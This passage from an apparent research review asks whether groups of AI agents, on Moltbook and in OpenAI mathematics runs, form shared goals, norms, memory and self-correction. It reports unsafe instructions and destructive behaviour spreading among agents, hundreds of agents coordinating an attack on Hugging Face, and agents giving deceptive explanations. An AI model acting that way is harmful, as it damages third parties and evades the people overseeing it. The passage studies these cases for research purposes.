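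Timing is only indirect evidence of steering. An unreliable server can make an autonomous agent post irregularly, and a person can dictate an agent's posts without changing its timer. Li's main support for the method is a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. But Li attributes a burst of regular posting in the days after the restart to timer-driven agents needing no manual set-up, which is hard to reconcile with operators having to log their agents in. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the case against treating the religion or the manifestos as the agents' own idea is strong.

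### Whether norms or aims lasted on Moltbook

Nobody gave Moltbook's agents a common goal. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that they took part in the site on the side, while working as personal assistants or coding tools. There is also little sign that they developed a common goal themselves. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a study by Yee and Sharma in which agents succeeded at 6.7 percent of cooperative tasks, which is enough to detect some coordination but not to show that the agents were good at it.

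Much of the conversation was also shallow. *Interaction Theater* (2026) found that 65 percent of comments shared no distinctive vocabulary with the post they appeared under. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 percent in human social networks. Agents can produce a busy site by responding separately to whatever appears in front of them.

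In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used about 290,000 posts from the site's first 12 days to test whether the agents influenced one another. They checked whether each agent's new posts resembled its earlier popular posts more than its unpopular ones. The agents moved toward their popular posts no more than they would by chance, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the scores. Commenting on a post also did not make an agent's later writing more similar to that post.

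The same study tested for shared memory by publishing 45 posts that asked agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid references to accounts or posts. Old posts stayed on Moltbook longer than any agent's context lasted, but there is little sign that the agents consulted them. The result is also relevant to consistency, because the agents had no procedure for reaching a joint judgment and did not reach one informally.

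Kopteva (2026) found a similar pattern in later data. For *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, she repeatedly sampled the site from April and measured the average content of the posts. Samples lost much of their similarity to earlier ones within several hours, and there was no strong weekly pattern in which it returned. These results concern the subjects the agents discussed, and a norm about how to behave could survive while the subjects changed.

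Caution may be one such norm. *MoltNet* (2026) cites a study by Manik and Wang in which posts with instructions an agent could carry out were more likely to attract warnings about unsafe behavior. This is a form of self-correction, but the group may not have developed it, because models trained to be careful would probably give the same warnings even if they had never met another agent. The warnings also could not remove a harmful post or stop its author. The four accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1 to 0.5 percent only after the platform intervened.

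Other studies found more social influence. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents drifted from their assigned roles toward the kinds of content that attracted votes. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), by contrast, describes behavior as mainly a product of the SOUL.md file. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that Moltbook had many of the statistical regularities of human communities. But human communities have these regularities without sharing a single aim, so the regularities are weak evidence that the agents shared one. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that the important factor is whether coordination serves a shared task with real consequences, which Moltbook lacked.

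### Cases between a directed team and a crowd

*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) surveys several groups that had more to do than Moltbook's agents but less direction than OpenAI's mathematicians. The table applies the four questions to three of them, using the survey's descriptions.

| Case | One goal? | Consistent judgments? | Lasting record? | Self-correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
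| Agents of Chaos: six agents with email, chat and their own virtual machines | None described | Doubtful: agents became confused about identity | Yes: files that return to the context and that agents can edit | Poor: unsafe instructions and destructive behavior spread between agents |
| TerraLingua: a simulated world with scarce resources and limited lifespans | None described beyond survival | Not covered | Yes: later agents use what earlier ones made | Not covered |
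| Spore.fun: agents that trade, post online and produce descendants | None described | Not covered | Partly: descendants inherit some of the parent's configuration | Markets may eliminate failures, but the group does not decide this |

In all three, something outlasts the individual agent, but none has a clear common goal. A lasting record is evidently much easier to build than a group agent. Such a record can also make failures worse, because an unsafe instruction saved in a file can affect an agent long after the conversation that introduced it.

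A group may also contain agents that notice a failure but cannot act on it. Jack Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which about a quarter of 100 mathematics agents objected to invalid results in a shared library but could not remove them. Human organisations usually give someone the authority to withdraw a false result.

The clearest case of agents organising themselves is the attack by hundreds of OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, which became public in July 2026. Understanding AI reports that the agents formed teams and divided up the work without being told to, and that they called themselves a "collective". The name is weak evidence of a joint aim, because models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable. The division of labour is better evidence, although OpenAI now trains some of its models to pursue objectives together, so training probably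 contributed to the cooperation.

### Logs and interventions that could decide

The most useful record of the Navier–Stokes run would show which agents and messages each step of the proof came from, and mark every prompt from staff. The case for a group agent would be stronger if the proof combined results from many threads and other agents had tested and corrected those results. If most of the proof came from one thread, the other agents were mainly searching alternatives.

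Logs cannot show what would have happened under other conditions, so researchers would also need to intervene. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the computation cost several million dollars, which makes repeating the whole run unlikely. The Euler problem would be more practical. Its 100 agents worked for about 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. Researchers could run several versions of it:

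- Give the agents the same number of tokens but block their messages. If they do as well, communication added little.
- Insert a false result under one agent's name. A group that corrects itself should reject it and repair any work that relied on it.
- Replace half the agents partway through. If the group's plan survives, its record is doing the work of a memory.
- Change the goal in a few agents' instructions, and see whether the others bring them back to the original problem or work around them.

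Researchers studying Moltbook lack records of what each agent had in its context when it posted, every human prompt, and every edit to the agent's SOUL.md file. With these records, they would not need to guess at human influence from timing. They could then hide vote counts from a random half of the agents to test for social influence, or remove the agents that started a custom and see whether newcomers kept it up. The 44-hour shutdown was a poor substitute for such experiments because it interrupted everything at once. Posts and comments about "my human" fell from 17.2 to 4.4 percent of the total, but the shutdown had disrupted both the operators and the site's suggestions, so the drop cannot be attributed to either one alone.

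Researchers can also ask the agents to explain their actions. Najarro and colleagues warn that these explanations can be wrong or deceptive, and recommend checking them against other evidence, such as tool calls and shared files. Patterns in the logs also need checking, since several apparent structures in Kopteva's data failed their control tests, including comparisons with shuffled data. Kopteva recommends choosing the measurements and controls in advance. Kopteva also hopes to use the method on working teams, whose members might all report normal progress while their understanding of the task diverges.
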